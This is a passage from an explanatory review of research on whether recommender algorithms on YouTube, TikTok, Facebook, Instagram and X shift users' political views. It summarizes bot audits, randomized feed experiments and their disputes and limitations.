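Browsing records show a person's choices but not what the recommender would have done alone. Ordinary bots can show that, but they don't capture real people's choices. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) combined the two methods by using counterfactual bots, which are automated accounts that each copy a real user's history and then follow a fixed rule.

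The histories came from a newer panel of 87,988 Americans, recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. From each selected history, the researchers took 120 videos that the person had watched in a row. Four bots, each logged in to a Google account with its history cleared, watched the first 60 in the original order. They stayed on each video for half as long as the person had, up to a limit, and halved the pauses between videos. This compressed several months of viewing into two or three days. After 60 videos, YouTube had the same viewing record for all four accounts.

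The bots then separated. The control bot watched the person's own next 60 videos. Another always took the top video in the sidebar, which is the one marked "up next". Another picked a sidebar video at random, and the last picked at random from the homepage. The researchers scored the partisanship of each video by its channel and calculated

estimated preference = partisanship of control bot's videos − partisanship of rule-following bot's videos

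Suppose a person's last 60 videos average 0.20, on a scale where higher numbers are further right, and the "up next" bot's average 0.12, a gap of 0.08. The two accounts had identical histories until they separated, so they differ only in whether the person or the recommender chose the later videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues therefore interpret the gap as the person's preference for partisan content beyond what the recommender would supply. If the recommender pulled people toward extremes, the bot's videos would be more partisan than the person's, and the gap would be negative.

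The gap was positive under all three rules. In a regression, the baseline gap was 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for random sidebar videos and 0.047 for the homepage, on a scale where one standard deviation across videos is 0.08. Each far-right video in the copied half added another 0.002 to 0.003, so 30 of them would add 0.06 to 0.09. For people who watched mostly centrist videos, the bots differed little. For heavy far-right viewers, the recommender's choices were clearly more moderate than their own. The gap did not change systematically over the 60 steps, and another experiment with far-left viewers had similar results.

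The researchers also checked whether a burst of far-right videos causes the recommender to suggest more partisan content. Earlier work had found that people watch more partisan content after such a burst. When the last six videos the bots copied from a person included three or four far-right ones, the person went on to watch more partisan videos than any of the rule-following bots. This suggests that the burst reflected a change in what the person wanted.

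### How quickly the recommender forgets

In another experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had bots follow a far-right viewer's watch history for 30 or 120 videos and then switch to a centrist viewer's history. They defined forgetting time as the number of videos after the switch until the recommendations looked like those of someone who had never watched far-right content.

The sidebar stopped reflecting the far-right history about 30 videos after the switch, whether that history was short or long. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but it adjusted more slowly after a long history, and a few far-right videos still appeared there 90 videos after the switch. Retention in a recommender loop therefore includes both what the person remembers and how long past viewing affects the platform's recommendations, which differs between pages of the same site.

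A sidebar that adapts after 30 centrist videos makes it easier to leave far-right content, but it may adapt just as readily to 30 extreme videos. The bots were also programmed to watch centrist videos regardless of what YouTube recommended. A real person trying to quit would see far-right suggestions during those first 30 videos and might click on one.

### Is the gap really a preference?

Earlier recommendations may have shaped the copied history. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) models a user's reaction to a recommendation as a function of their initial preference and their history with the system. Suppose two people watched the same 120 videos, but one held far-right views before using YouTube and the other acquired them from three years of recommendations. The bots would produce the same gap for both people, and the researchers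 would attribute it to preference each time.

The control bot's videos also partly reflect recommendations, because the person whose history it copied was using YouTube normally and probably found some of those 60 videos in the sidebar or on the homepage. Suppose the homepage offers 13 videos that score 0.05 and two that score 0.35. A bot that picks at random gets 0.09 on average. A viewer who likes partisan content picks one of the two at 0.35, and the comparison attributes the gap of 0.26 to the viewer's preference, although the viewer might never have found the video if YouTube hadn't offered it. A feed can therefore be more moderate than its user on average and still offer the videos that lead the user toward an extreme.

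The experiment shows what happens when a viewer starts letting the recommender choose, but not what the viewer would have watched on a site without recommendations. It is still strong evidence against part of the original accusation. Tufekci described a site whose autoplay led from Trump rallies to white supremacist rants, and the "up next" bots tested that path directly. When the researchers ran them in early 2023, the recommendations led heavy partisan viewers toward more moderate videos.

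### Before and after 2019

Tufekci wrote in 2018, and YouTube changed its recommender the following year. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility* (2019) reported more than 30 changes since January 2019 to reduce recommendations of harmful misinformation and "borderline content", which comes close to breaking the site's rules. It also reported that Americans' watch time of such content from "non-subscribed recommendations" had dropped by 70% on average between January and a four-week period in September and October 2019. That figure doesn't cover recommendations from channels that people already subscribed to. The omission matters because, in Chen and colleagues' data, 85% of the views of extremist videos came from people who subscribed to at least one extremist channel.

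The earliest recommendations in any of the studies above date from May 2019, when the changes had already begun. The only earlier data are the comments Ribeiro and colleagues collected and the first browsing panel, and neither includes the recommendations people saw. Auditors can't collect them now because the old system no longer exists. For this reason, Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit the conclusions from their bots to the period after 2019.

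The low number of rabbit holes in 2020 could mean that YouTube never radicalized many people, or that it did so before 2019 and the people most open to extremist content had already subscribed by the time anyone measured. Chen and colleagues raise the second possibility, and add that even the 2018 survey may have come too late to capture people's attitudes before YouTube influenced them.

The browsing panel is the best evidence on the earlier period, since most of its data predates the changes. It shows no trend toward extremes within sessions and no growth in the far-right audience. But an audience can stay the same size while some people leave and others join, and a slow change over many months might not show up within a single session.

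### Averages and the heaviest viewers

The lack of a trend within sessions, the drift toward moderately conservative content that Brown and colleagues found, and the small rise in slant among Haroon and colleagues' bots are all averages, which can hide a strong effect on a few people. Extremist viewing is concentrated among a few people. In Chen and colleagues' sample, 0.6% of participants, or about seven people, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels.

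The counterfactual bots are the best source on this group. Only 1.1% of the available histories were in the far-right category, so the researchers oversampled it, drawing 93 of their 125 histories from it. The result for the heaviest viewers still depends on just 17 histories, and none of these studies recorded the recommendations that such people saw in the years before they became heavy viewers.

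Rare events also matter on a large platform. About 1% of Chen and colleagues' participants met all four conditions for a rabbit hole that ended at an extremist video. YouTube has over 250 million active users in the United States, so 1% would be about 2.5 million people. Meeting the conditions required only a single visit, so most of them may have closed the video after a minute.

### TikTok in 2025 and 2026

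Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 automated accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. A language model classified each video as matching the account's interests or not, based on the video's description and a transcript of its audio. The account watched matching videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them, and skipped the others after a second or two. Each account first watched at least 25 videos on its assigned topic, then spent up to an hour a day on TikTok's For You page, usually for 15 days.

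Accounts that began with only a polarizing topic received very different amounts of content on it, depending on the topic. The eight accounts for US politics received 5,117 political videos, and politics soon made up 60% to 80% of their feeds and stayed in that range. The eight for the flat-earth conspiracy received 735 videos on their topic, those for vaccines 126, and those for climate change only six. In the last two groups, cooking videos gradually came to dominate the feeds.

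The bots contributed to the recommender's apparent calming effect. The researchers had programmed them to like every cooking video they saw, so each one led to more. A user who cared only about vaccines would have skipped the cooking videos and might have had a different feed. The political accounts followed the same rule but weren't drawn away from politics, so the topic clearly matters. The supply of videos on each topic may explain part of the difference, although Pecher and colleagues found that hashtags about vaccines and US politics were similarly popular.

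Accounts with one political stance mostly received videos that shared it. The feed matched them almost immediately, and the balance then held steady over the 15 days, like a loop at a stable fixed point. Four accounts that liked videos from both sides mostly received videos opposing right-wing politics, and the share of these videos grew slightly, from about 85% to 90%. Pecher and colleagues note that events in the United States at the time may explain this. Their measure records only which side a video takes, so a feed that went from mild to extreme videos on the same side would appear unchanged.

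### Giving users control

Bots have no preferences of their own, and outside researchers can't see inside TikTok's recommender. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) avoided both problems by building their own recommender and having real people use it, in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* In late 2021, 102 Americans each voted up or down on 30 political news articles, and the system retrained itself after every vote. Half of the participants could only vote. The others could also use sliders to change how much they saw of each of 11 topics and how liberal or conservative the articles on each one were.

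The researchers scored articles from −2 (extreme liberal) to +2 (extreme conservative) and defined extremeness as the average distance from zero of each person's 200 top-ranked articles. Extremeness fell by 0.08 among people who could only vote, which could be chance. The researchers had expected it to rise in this group, as the filter-bubble account predicts. Among people with sliders, it fell by 0.20.

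The effect of the sliders depended on how extreme people's recommendations were at first. For people with the most extreme recommendations, extremeness fell by 0.40 with sliders and barely changed without them. For those with the least extreme recommendations, it rose by 0.15 with sliders and fell by 0.12 without them. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues suggest that people may be looking for a "sweet spot" of extremeness. If so, demand would move a feed away from both the extremes and the center.

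The groups were small, with 34 people at each starting level, and none of these differences between people with and without sliders meets the stricter threshold the researchers calculated to allow for multiple tests. The drop in diversity is more certain. In about an hour, the variety of political stances in the recommendations fell by 0.17 with sliders and 0.16 without, on a scale from 0 to 1, though neither group's feeds became more extreme on average.

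## Whether a changed feed changes attitudes

Audits and browsing records show what people see and watch, but not what they think afterwards. To test the uptake link, researchers randomly assign people to different feeds and then survey them. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in their answers must come from the feed or from chance. These experiments have produced mostly null results and a few small effects that depend on what the researchers changed.

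### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. For three months, one group of users saw the newest posts first, while a control group kept the platforms' ranking. The academics worked with Meta, which owns both platforms and had agreed not to censor the findings. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). They had accepted an invitation at the top of their feeds, and the researchers asked them to complete five surveys, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

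The change greatly altered what people saw and did. Those with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But their issue polarization, affective polarization and political knowledge did not differ significantly from the control group's. Cunningham's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* puts the effect of Meta's feed experiments on affective polarization below 0.03 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread).

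The same project did find that a feed can affect what people know. In a companion experiment, Guess and other researchers removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. These users saw much less political news. Their polarization did not change, but Princeton SPIA reports that they knew markedly less about the news. Guess explained that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

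A chronological feed changes many things at once, so a null result could hide effects that cancel out. Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test*, suggest that an increase in hate speech and untrustworthy news may have offset the benefit of a more diverse feed. The evidence fits their suggestion about untrustworthy news but not the one about hate speech, at least on Facebook, where Guess and colleagues found that uncivil content and slurs became less common.

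The comparison also depends on which posts the feeds draw from. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* argues that a chronological feed of only friends' original posts would probably perform very differently. In 2023, another team switched the algorithmic feed on and off for users of X, which changed some of their political opinions but not their affective polarization.

### Emergency changes to the control feed

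Facebook's algorithm changed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election to limit misinformation about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these measures. The control group therefore spent part of the experiment with a version of the algorithm that limited misinformation more than usual.

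To estimate the consequences, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset covering views of more than a thousand news sources. They found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower between November 3, 2020 and March 8, 2021. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in a chronological feed, an algorithmic feed of the same length would contain about 59. Undoing a 24% drop would raise that number to about 78, so the gap would shrink from 41% to 22%.

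That calculation is only approximate. Exposure was lower during little more than half of the experiment, and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues also note that a surge of false claims after the election may have hidden part of the emergency measures' effect.

The original paper acknowledged that its results might have been different with another ranking system. Bagchi and colleagues consider this insufficient because the control condition changed during the experiment. The dispute later widened to the whole collaboration. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, which answers two of the academics on Meta's project, objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the measures and questions the reliability of the data.

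The criticism mainly affects the claim that Facebook's algorithm protects people from untrustworthy content. Readers could easily have assumed that this claim held in ordinary times, when the algorithm may offer much less protection.

The change to Facebook's algorithm casts less doubt on the finding about attitudes. Users were still randomly assigned to feeds, so the surveys fairly compare a chronological feed with the algorithm as it was in late 2020. Facebook's usual algorithm would have shown the control group more misinformation, which might have polarized them more. But in another experiment in the same project, users saw 28% less content from sources that repeatedly post misinformation, with no measurable effect on their attitudes.

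### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users from September 24 to December 23, 2020. Unlike the chronological feed, the experiment targeted the filter bubble directly. For people in the treatment group, the researchers moved all posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feed, whether or not the posts were about politics. To identify like-minded sources, they used a Facebook classifier that estimated each person's political leaning, and they estimated the leaning of pages and groups from their audiences.

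| Share of what people saw | Control group | Treatment group |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Posts from sources leaning the other way | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Posts from sources that were neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Uncivil posts, from any source | 3.15% | 2.81% |
| Posts from repeat sources of misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% |

Nyhan and colleagues compared the groups on eight measures, including affective polarization, extreme ideology and belief in false claims about the election. Seven of the estimated differences were no larger than 0.03 standard deviations, and they could rule out effects of 0.12 or more on all eight. The largest estimate, 0.056, was for how consistently people's votes and views of candidates matched their ideology. If it was real, seeing less like-minded content made people slightly more partisan. They also looked for effects in subgroups,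 such as people with extreme views or very one-sided feeds. None of the 272 subgroup estimates was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

Meta's emergency measures also overlapped with this experiment. But both groups had algorithmic feeds, so the measures probably affected both and left the comparison largely intact.

The null result is less surprising given how little of Facebook is about politics. On a typical day, someone in the treatment group saw 92 posts from like-minded sources instead of 143. Only about 7% of the median American user's feed is political. If that share held for the missing 51 posts, the treatment removed three or four like-minded political posts a day, and participants still had television, friends and other websites. Nyhan and colleagues add that opinions are especially hard to change during a contentious presidential election.

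They also note that increasing like-minded content might polarize people more than reducing it depolarizes them. For ethical reasons, they tested only a reduction. They could not undo the effects of earlier years on Facebook, although they found no sign that results differed with how long someone had used it.

People who were shown fewer like-minded posts reacted to fewer of them in total, but they became more likely to react to each one they saw. They also became less likely to react to each post from the other side. A recommender that learned from these reactions might have shown more like-minded posts again. The return link would then have helped to restore the old feed, whether or not people's opinions had changed.

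### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Researchers who build their own site can make its feed more one-sided and let people choose what to watch from it. Liu, Baum and colleagues, whose 2023 draft criticized the popular account of YouTube, ran four such experiments with 8,883 Americans and published the final results in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025). The first, in 2021, used videos about gun control, and the others, in 2022 and 2024, used videos about the minimum wage.

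In the first three experiments, participants watched an initial video on a site that resembled YouTube and then chose the next one from four recommendations. They could watch up to five videos and had to watch each for at least 30 seconds. The recommendations came from YouTube's real network, but the researchers changed the mix. Two of the four recommendations took the same side as the last video in the balanced version, and three did in the slanted version; the rest took the other side. Participants answered questions about the policy a week before and immediately afterwards, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

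The slanted mix had a detectable effect on these scores in only two groups, both in the third experiment, whose participants came from the survey company YouGov. Conservatives with slanted recommendations ended up 0.03 points more conservative than those with balanced ones. Among moderates who began with a conservative video, the difference was 0.05. Neither result appeared in the second experiment, which covered the same issue with participants from another recruitment service. For conservatives in the gun control experiment, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval was 0.04, which is the effect there would be if 16% of them had moved up one step on every five-point question.

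The treatment also had only a small effect on what people watched. The slanted mix raised the share of chosen videos that supported the viewer's own side by 6 percentage points for liberals and 12 for conservatives. Over four choices, that is an average of a quarter to half a video more. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a moderately more slanted list of recommendations has little effect in one sitting, but weaker evidence about the effect of watching a much more one-sided set of videos.

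A larger difference in viewing did have an effect. The researchers chose each moderate's first video at random. Among moderates with slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video ended up with slightly more conservative views than those who started with a liberal one. The first video also determined which side most later recommendations came from, so the comparison is roughly between a mostly conservative session and a mostly liberal one. With balanced recommendations, the researchers found no clear difference. The result for slanted recommendations shows that moderates' opinions can move within half an hour and that the surveys could detect the change.

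The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" hypothesis by giving 1,032 people a fixed sequence of minimum wage videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. Liu and colleagues showed liberals and conservatives videos from their own side, and showed moderates videos from either side. The increasingly extreme sequences had no more effect on any group's opinions than the constant ones. Moderates again moved toward whichever side they were shown.

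Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether escalation itself radicalizes people, but extreme videos about the minimum wage are very different from white supremacist rants. They avoided subjects such as white nationalism and vaccine skepticism because of the ethical risks. The team chose gun control partly for its links to conspiracy theories about school shootings, and the minimum wage because opinion on it is less divided by party.

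Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average. Liu and colleagues point out that this is much longer than in most comparable experiments, which had a median exposure of 101 seconds, and that some of those shorter experiments still changed opinions. But one session can't test the long exposure Tufekci describes, and the recommendations weren't based on participants' viewing history. The researchers found no stronger effects by age, education, political interest or YouTube use, though they could have missed a small susceptible group. They had trouble recruiting even this many people for such a long task, and warn that controlled experiments may never be able to detect much smaller effects.

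### News recommenders in Germany and the United States

Ludwig and colleagues did find an effect of ideological slant, but only for some people. They ran online experiments with 1,786 people in Germany and 1,306 in the United States, using thousands of real news articles about migration. They asked other people in each country to rate some of the articles, then trained a recommender to predict what readers with a given political orientation and level of political interest would prefer. One version favored articles that suited the participant's politics and another offered a balanced selection, while a control group received articles at random.

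In both countries, the version that favored participants' own politics increased ideological polarization among moderates. The researchers found no such pattern for affective polarization.

The result is consistent with the YouTube experiments, in which moderates also moved. Every article in these experiments concerned a political issue, so the result also suggests that the null results on Facebook partly reflect how little politics people see there. But a moderate who takes a clearer side is still far from radicalized, and people who already held strong views did not become more extreme in the same way. Ludwig and colleagues had noted beforehand that such people may have little room to move further.

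In Germany, the balanced recommender reduced affective polarization among moderates but increased it among people with extreme views. This resembles the repulsion that Araújo assumed in one version of a simulation, though the recommender affected feelings toward parties instead of opinions on an issue. The American data did not show the same pattern, so the German result is weak support for the idea that balanced feeds backfire.

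### Hostile posts on X

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) focused on how hostile political posts were rather than which side they came from. Participants installed a browser extension that rearranged X's "For You" feed as it loaded, so the study did not need X's cooperation. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives the full design and results.

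A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity toward the other party, opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and support for undemocratic practices or political violence. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Before any intervention, such posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

The experiment took place during the 2024 US presidential campaign and lasted ten days, with feeds unchanged for the first three. All 1,256 people who completed it were Democrats or Republicans. In one trial, with 727 people, the researchers moved hostile posts far down the feed for the treatment group. In a parallel trial, with 529 people, they added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics. Each trial had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

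The day after the experiment ended, participants rated the opposing party on a feeling thermometer from 0 to 100. People who had seen fewer hostile posts rated it 2.11 points warmer than their control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more rated it 2.48 points colder than theirs did (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be very small. But the two trials used separate participants and found effects in opposite directions, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Democrats and Republicans responded similarly.

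Short surveys inside the feed gave similar results, with shifts of 3.24 points warmer and 2.56 points colder. Anger and sadness fell by 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale in the first trial and rose by similar amounts in the second, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey. About three quarters of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

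The first treatment cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% and the second increased it by only 23%, yet the shifts in feeling were about equally large. The only hostile posts the second treatment added were attacks on the other party from the reader's own side, which may have an especially strong effect. The true effects could also differ considerably, because the intervals are so wide.

### Why hostility may matter more than slant

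This result is compatible with the findings of Guess and colleagues because the researchers changed different things, although an expert reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain presents it as a direct challenge. A post that argues against a higher minimum wage is slanted but may be polite, while a post that calls the other party's voters traitors encourages readers to dislike them. The thermometer measures such feelings. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that people whose feeds contained more posts expressing partisan animosity felt colder toward the other party at the end of the study.

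A feed can also become much less one-sided while its hostility hardly changes. On Facebook, Nyhan and colleagues removed about 50 like-minded posts a day, but people saw only 1.24 fewer uncivil ones. On X, participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile, so cutting hostile posts by 91% removed about 15. The definitions of "uncivil" and "hostile" differ, but the gap between 1.24 and 15 posts is too wide for that to be the full explanation. Replacing posts from one side with posts from the other may also replace insults aimed at the opposing party with insults aimed at the reader's own.

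However, the experiments differ in other ways that could explain the results. Piccardi and colleagues excluded people whose feeds contained less than 5% political content, and about a third of what the remaining participants saw was political. They studied X in 2024, while the Meta experiments studied Facebook and Instagram in 2020. Moving hostile posts down also removed about a third of the political posts from view, so some of the warmer feelings may have come from seeing less politics. Another treatment group that lost as many polite political posts would have tested this.

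Few studies directly compare content and tone. In *Divided by the Algorithm?*, Ludwig, Grote and colleagues tested content-based and sentiment-based news recommendations with 750 people and described the effects on polarization as limited.

A much larger experiment partly supports the idea that hostility matters. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of American desktop users between September 2024 and February 2025. The researchers assigned 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five new ranking systems. Across all five, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant change. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 points. Part of that narrowing came from cooler feelings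 toward their own party, which a survey about the other party alone would not have measured.

One of the new systems promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and on its own had no significant effect on polarization. Another promoted the same qualities but also moved insults and outrage down the feed, and it reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations. The researchers could not statistically distinguish the two systems, so the results don't establish that moving hostile posts down made the difference.

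Another system added news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political views, until news made up as much as 15% of the feed. It reduced polarization by 0.044 standard deviations without moving any hostile posts down. People in this group didn't score significantly higher on a test of news knowledge, so it is unclear why their feelings changed. The added posts may have diluted the hostile ones, or the range of viewpoints may have had an effect. Across the five systems, the researchers found no significant change in support for partisan violence, the survey outcome closest to radicalization.

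## What remains after exposure: followed accounts, rankings and posts

Most of the experiments described so far measured people during a treatment or shortly after it, but effects of the same feed can fade at very different speeds. The anger that Piccardi and colleagues measured while people scrolled was no longer detectable a day after the experiment, but someone who follows a new account in a moment of anger will keep seeing its posts until they unfollow it. A feed can also have lasting effects on other people. For example, it can raise an article's popularity score, which moves the article up everyone's list, or an author can learn from it what gets shared.

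### Switching X's algorithm on and off

X lets people choose between an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following", which shows posts from the accounts they follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help, which 4,965 people finished. In July 2023 they randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, until a final survey.

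Before the experiment, 3,759 of these people had been using the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and 1,206 the chronological one. Within each group, the researchers compared people they had switched to the other feed with people who stayed on the same one.

Switching the algorithm on moved an index of opinions about policy and current news by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off had no detectable effect, with an estimate of 0.02 in the same direction. Neither change detectably affected affective polarization or which party people identified with. The raw answers to three of the questions, in percent, show the pattern:

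| Group | People | Shared Republican priorities | Called investigations of Trump unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed on chronological feed | 626 | 37.8 | 19.6 | 33.4 |
| Switched to algorithmic feed | 580 | 42.5 | 25.2 | 40.9 |
| Stayed on algorithmic feed | 1,918 | 43.3 | 23.4 | 41.0 |
| Switched to chronological feed | 1,841 | 44.3 | 22.4 | 40.2 |

The three groups that had recently used the algorithm gave similar answers, while people who stayed on the chronological feed answered differently.

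The asymmetry between switching the algorithm on and switching it off is unlikely to be due to chance. If switching it off undid the effect of switching it on, the two estimates would add up to zero. They add up to 0.14, and the published figures imply a standard error of about 0.05 for that sum. This test is needed because a significant result next to a nonsignificant one doesn't prove that the two differ, especially when one comparison has only about a third as many people as the other.

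### The accounts people keep following

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm's effect persists through the accounts people follow. The algorithmic feed contained far fewer posts from news organizations than the chronological feed (11% versus 27%) and more from political activists (27% versus 22%). By the end of the experiment, people who had switched to the algorithmic feed followed more conservative activists than those who had stayed on the chronological one, by 0.18 standard deviations. People who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change whom they followed. The proposed explanation is that they had started following such activists earlier, and the chronological feed kept showing them those activists' posts.

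The best evidence for this comes from a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts a participant would see under each setting. At the end of the experiment, posts from conservative accounts were 9 percentage points (60%) more common in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithmic setting for seven weeks than in those of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. The groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment. The algorithm had therefore changed what the people who switched would see even without it, which is the return link in the loop.

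The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 16 points. Only 599 participants ran the extension at the end. If about a quarter of them started on the chronological feed, as in the full sample, the comparison includes roughly 145 people.

The results also allow a rough estimate of retention. Suppose that the algorithm had once moved its long-term users by the same 0.12 standard deviations. The confidence interval for switching it off runs from about −0.03 to 0.06, so seven weeks without the algorithm undid at most about 0.03 of the shift, and at least three quarters of it remained. (The 0.12 is itself uncertain, so the true share could be considerably lower.)

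Even opinions that would otherwise fade quickly can hold steady if the same activists keep posting to someone's chronological feed, so a lasting change in opinion doesn't mean that people have long memories. Much of the effect may persist through the list of followed accounts, which outlasts any single visit to the site, much as an agent's notes outlast a session.

### How well the experiment supports this explanation

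The persistence of the effect is inferred from the asymmetry, because the people who switched to the algorithm were still using it when they answered the final survey, and the researchers did not then switch them back. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) nevertheless reports that the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed. In T-invariant's interview *Social Networks*, Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, one of the researchers, calls the phenomenon a "ratchet effect", but says they did not design the experiment to measure very long-term effects and can't say how long this one lasts.

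The two comparisons also involve different kinds of people. Those who began on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default, and were more likely to have a college education (63% versus 56%) and to use X for hard news (73% versus 68%). Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that they couldn't adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. Someone who left the algorithmic feed because its recommendations irritated or tempted them might react unusually strongly to going back.

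Many of the chronological users had probably used the algorithmic feed before, because it was the default and had existed since 2016. If its effects were permanent, these users should already have shown them, and switching the feed on again should have changed them less. Perhaps the earlier effects had faded, which would mean they were not permanent, or the algorithm had favored different posts before Elon Musk bought Twitter. Either explanation would be compatible with the new results.

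The researchers did not randomly assign anyone to follow activists, so some participants may have changed their minds first and then looked for accounts that agreed with them. The researchers also knew the followed accounts of only 556 of the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed. A better test would give people the algorithmic feed for seven weeks, return everyone to the chronological feed, and restore the original list of followed accounts for a random half. If opinions moved back only in that half, the newly followed accounts would be sustaining the change.

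Gauthier and colleagues find some support in experiments that paid people to leave a platform. A 2018 experiment on Facebook reduced political polarization, whereas Meta's chronological feeds had no detectable effect in 2020. Leaving Facebook removes the posts of followed accounts, which a chronological feed still shows. But leaving also removes everything else on Facebook, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the followed accounts.

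The shift in opinions came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The algorithm also promoted liberal activists, whose share of posts rose from 13% to 16%, but people did not follow more of them. Zhuravskaya takes this as an indirect sign that conservative posts were more engaging, though she says the study can't distinguish this from a deliberate preference by X's owner. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi also says the effect comes from amplifying engaging posts, and notes that the same kind of ranking could favor other politics elsewhere.

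A ratchet can hold a change in place without making it grow. For the loop to amplify itself, the newly followed accounts would have to lead people to still more such accounts, and a single measurement after seven weeks can't show whether they do. The table gives weak evidence against amplification. People who had used the algorithm for seven weeks answered much like those who had already been using it before the experiment, which would fit a shift that levels off quickly. But the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

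### Rankings that earlier readers have changed

A popularity ranking passes one person's behavior on to others, unlike a follow list, which mostly affects its owner. A loop can therefore form even if no individual changes. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built a small news site to test such a loop in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. They first released the results in October 2025.

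Each visitor saw a list of ten articles about the same event, two from each of five political positions, ranging from extreme left to extreme right. The visitor clicked on one and then reported whether they would like or share it on social media. The site added points to the article's score as follows:

points in the ranking for the reader's own side = 1 + η if the reader liked or shared the article, otherwise 1

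points in the rankings for other readers = (1 − λ) × the same amount

η sets the reward for likes and shares, and λ sets the degree of personalization. With both at zero, each click gives an article one point in a single ranking shared by all readers. With η at 100 and λ at 1, a left-leaning reader who clicks on and likes an article gives it 101 points in the ranking for left-leaning readers and none in the rankings for readers in the center or on the right.

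To measure how people behave without a loop, the researchers showed 432 participants randomly ordered lists of articles. Participants were about 9% more likely to click an article for each step up the list, and so about twice as likely to click the top article as the bottom one. They generally preferred articles that matched their own position. Those at either extreme liked or shared about half of what they clicked, compared with 30% to 40% for everyone else.

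Together, these habits could form a loop. Readers with extreme views give more likes, which move extreme articles up the list for their side. Moderate readers on that side then click on those articles more often, partly because they are near the top, even if the moderates have not become more extreme themselves.

The main experiment had another 1,534 participants and used 24 separate rankings, three for each combination of four topics and two scoring rules. About 253 people used each ranking, one after another, and each person's choice changed the order that later participants saw. Participants saw only one list per topic, so they never saw how their own clicks changed the ranking.

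Under the rule with personalization and a large reward for likes, left-leaning and right-leaning readers clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often than under the click-only rule, and on centrist articles 15% to 20% less often. Centrist readers' clicks did not change significantly. The average extremeness of clicked articles rose for all four topics, though not significantly for climate change. The gap between left-leaning and right-leaning readers' choices widened for every topic except gender policies.

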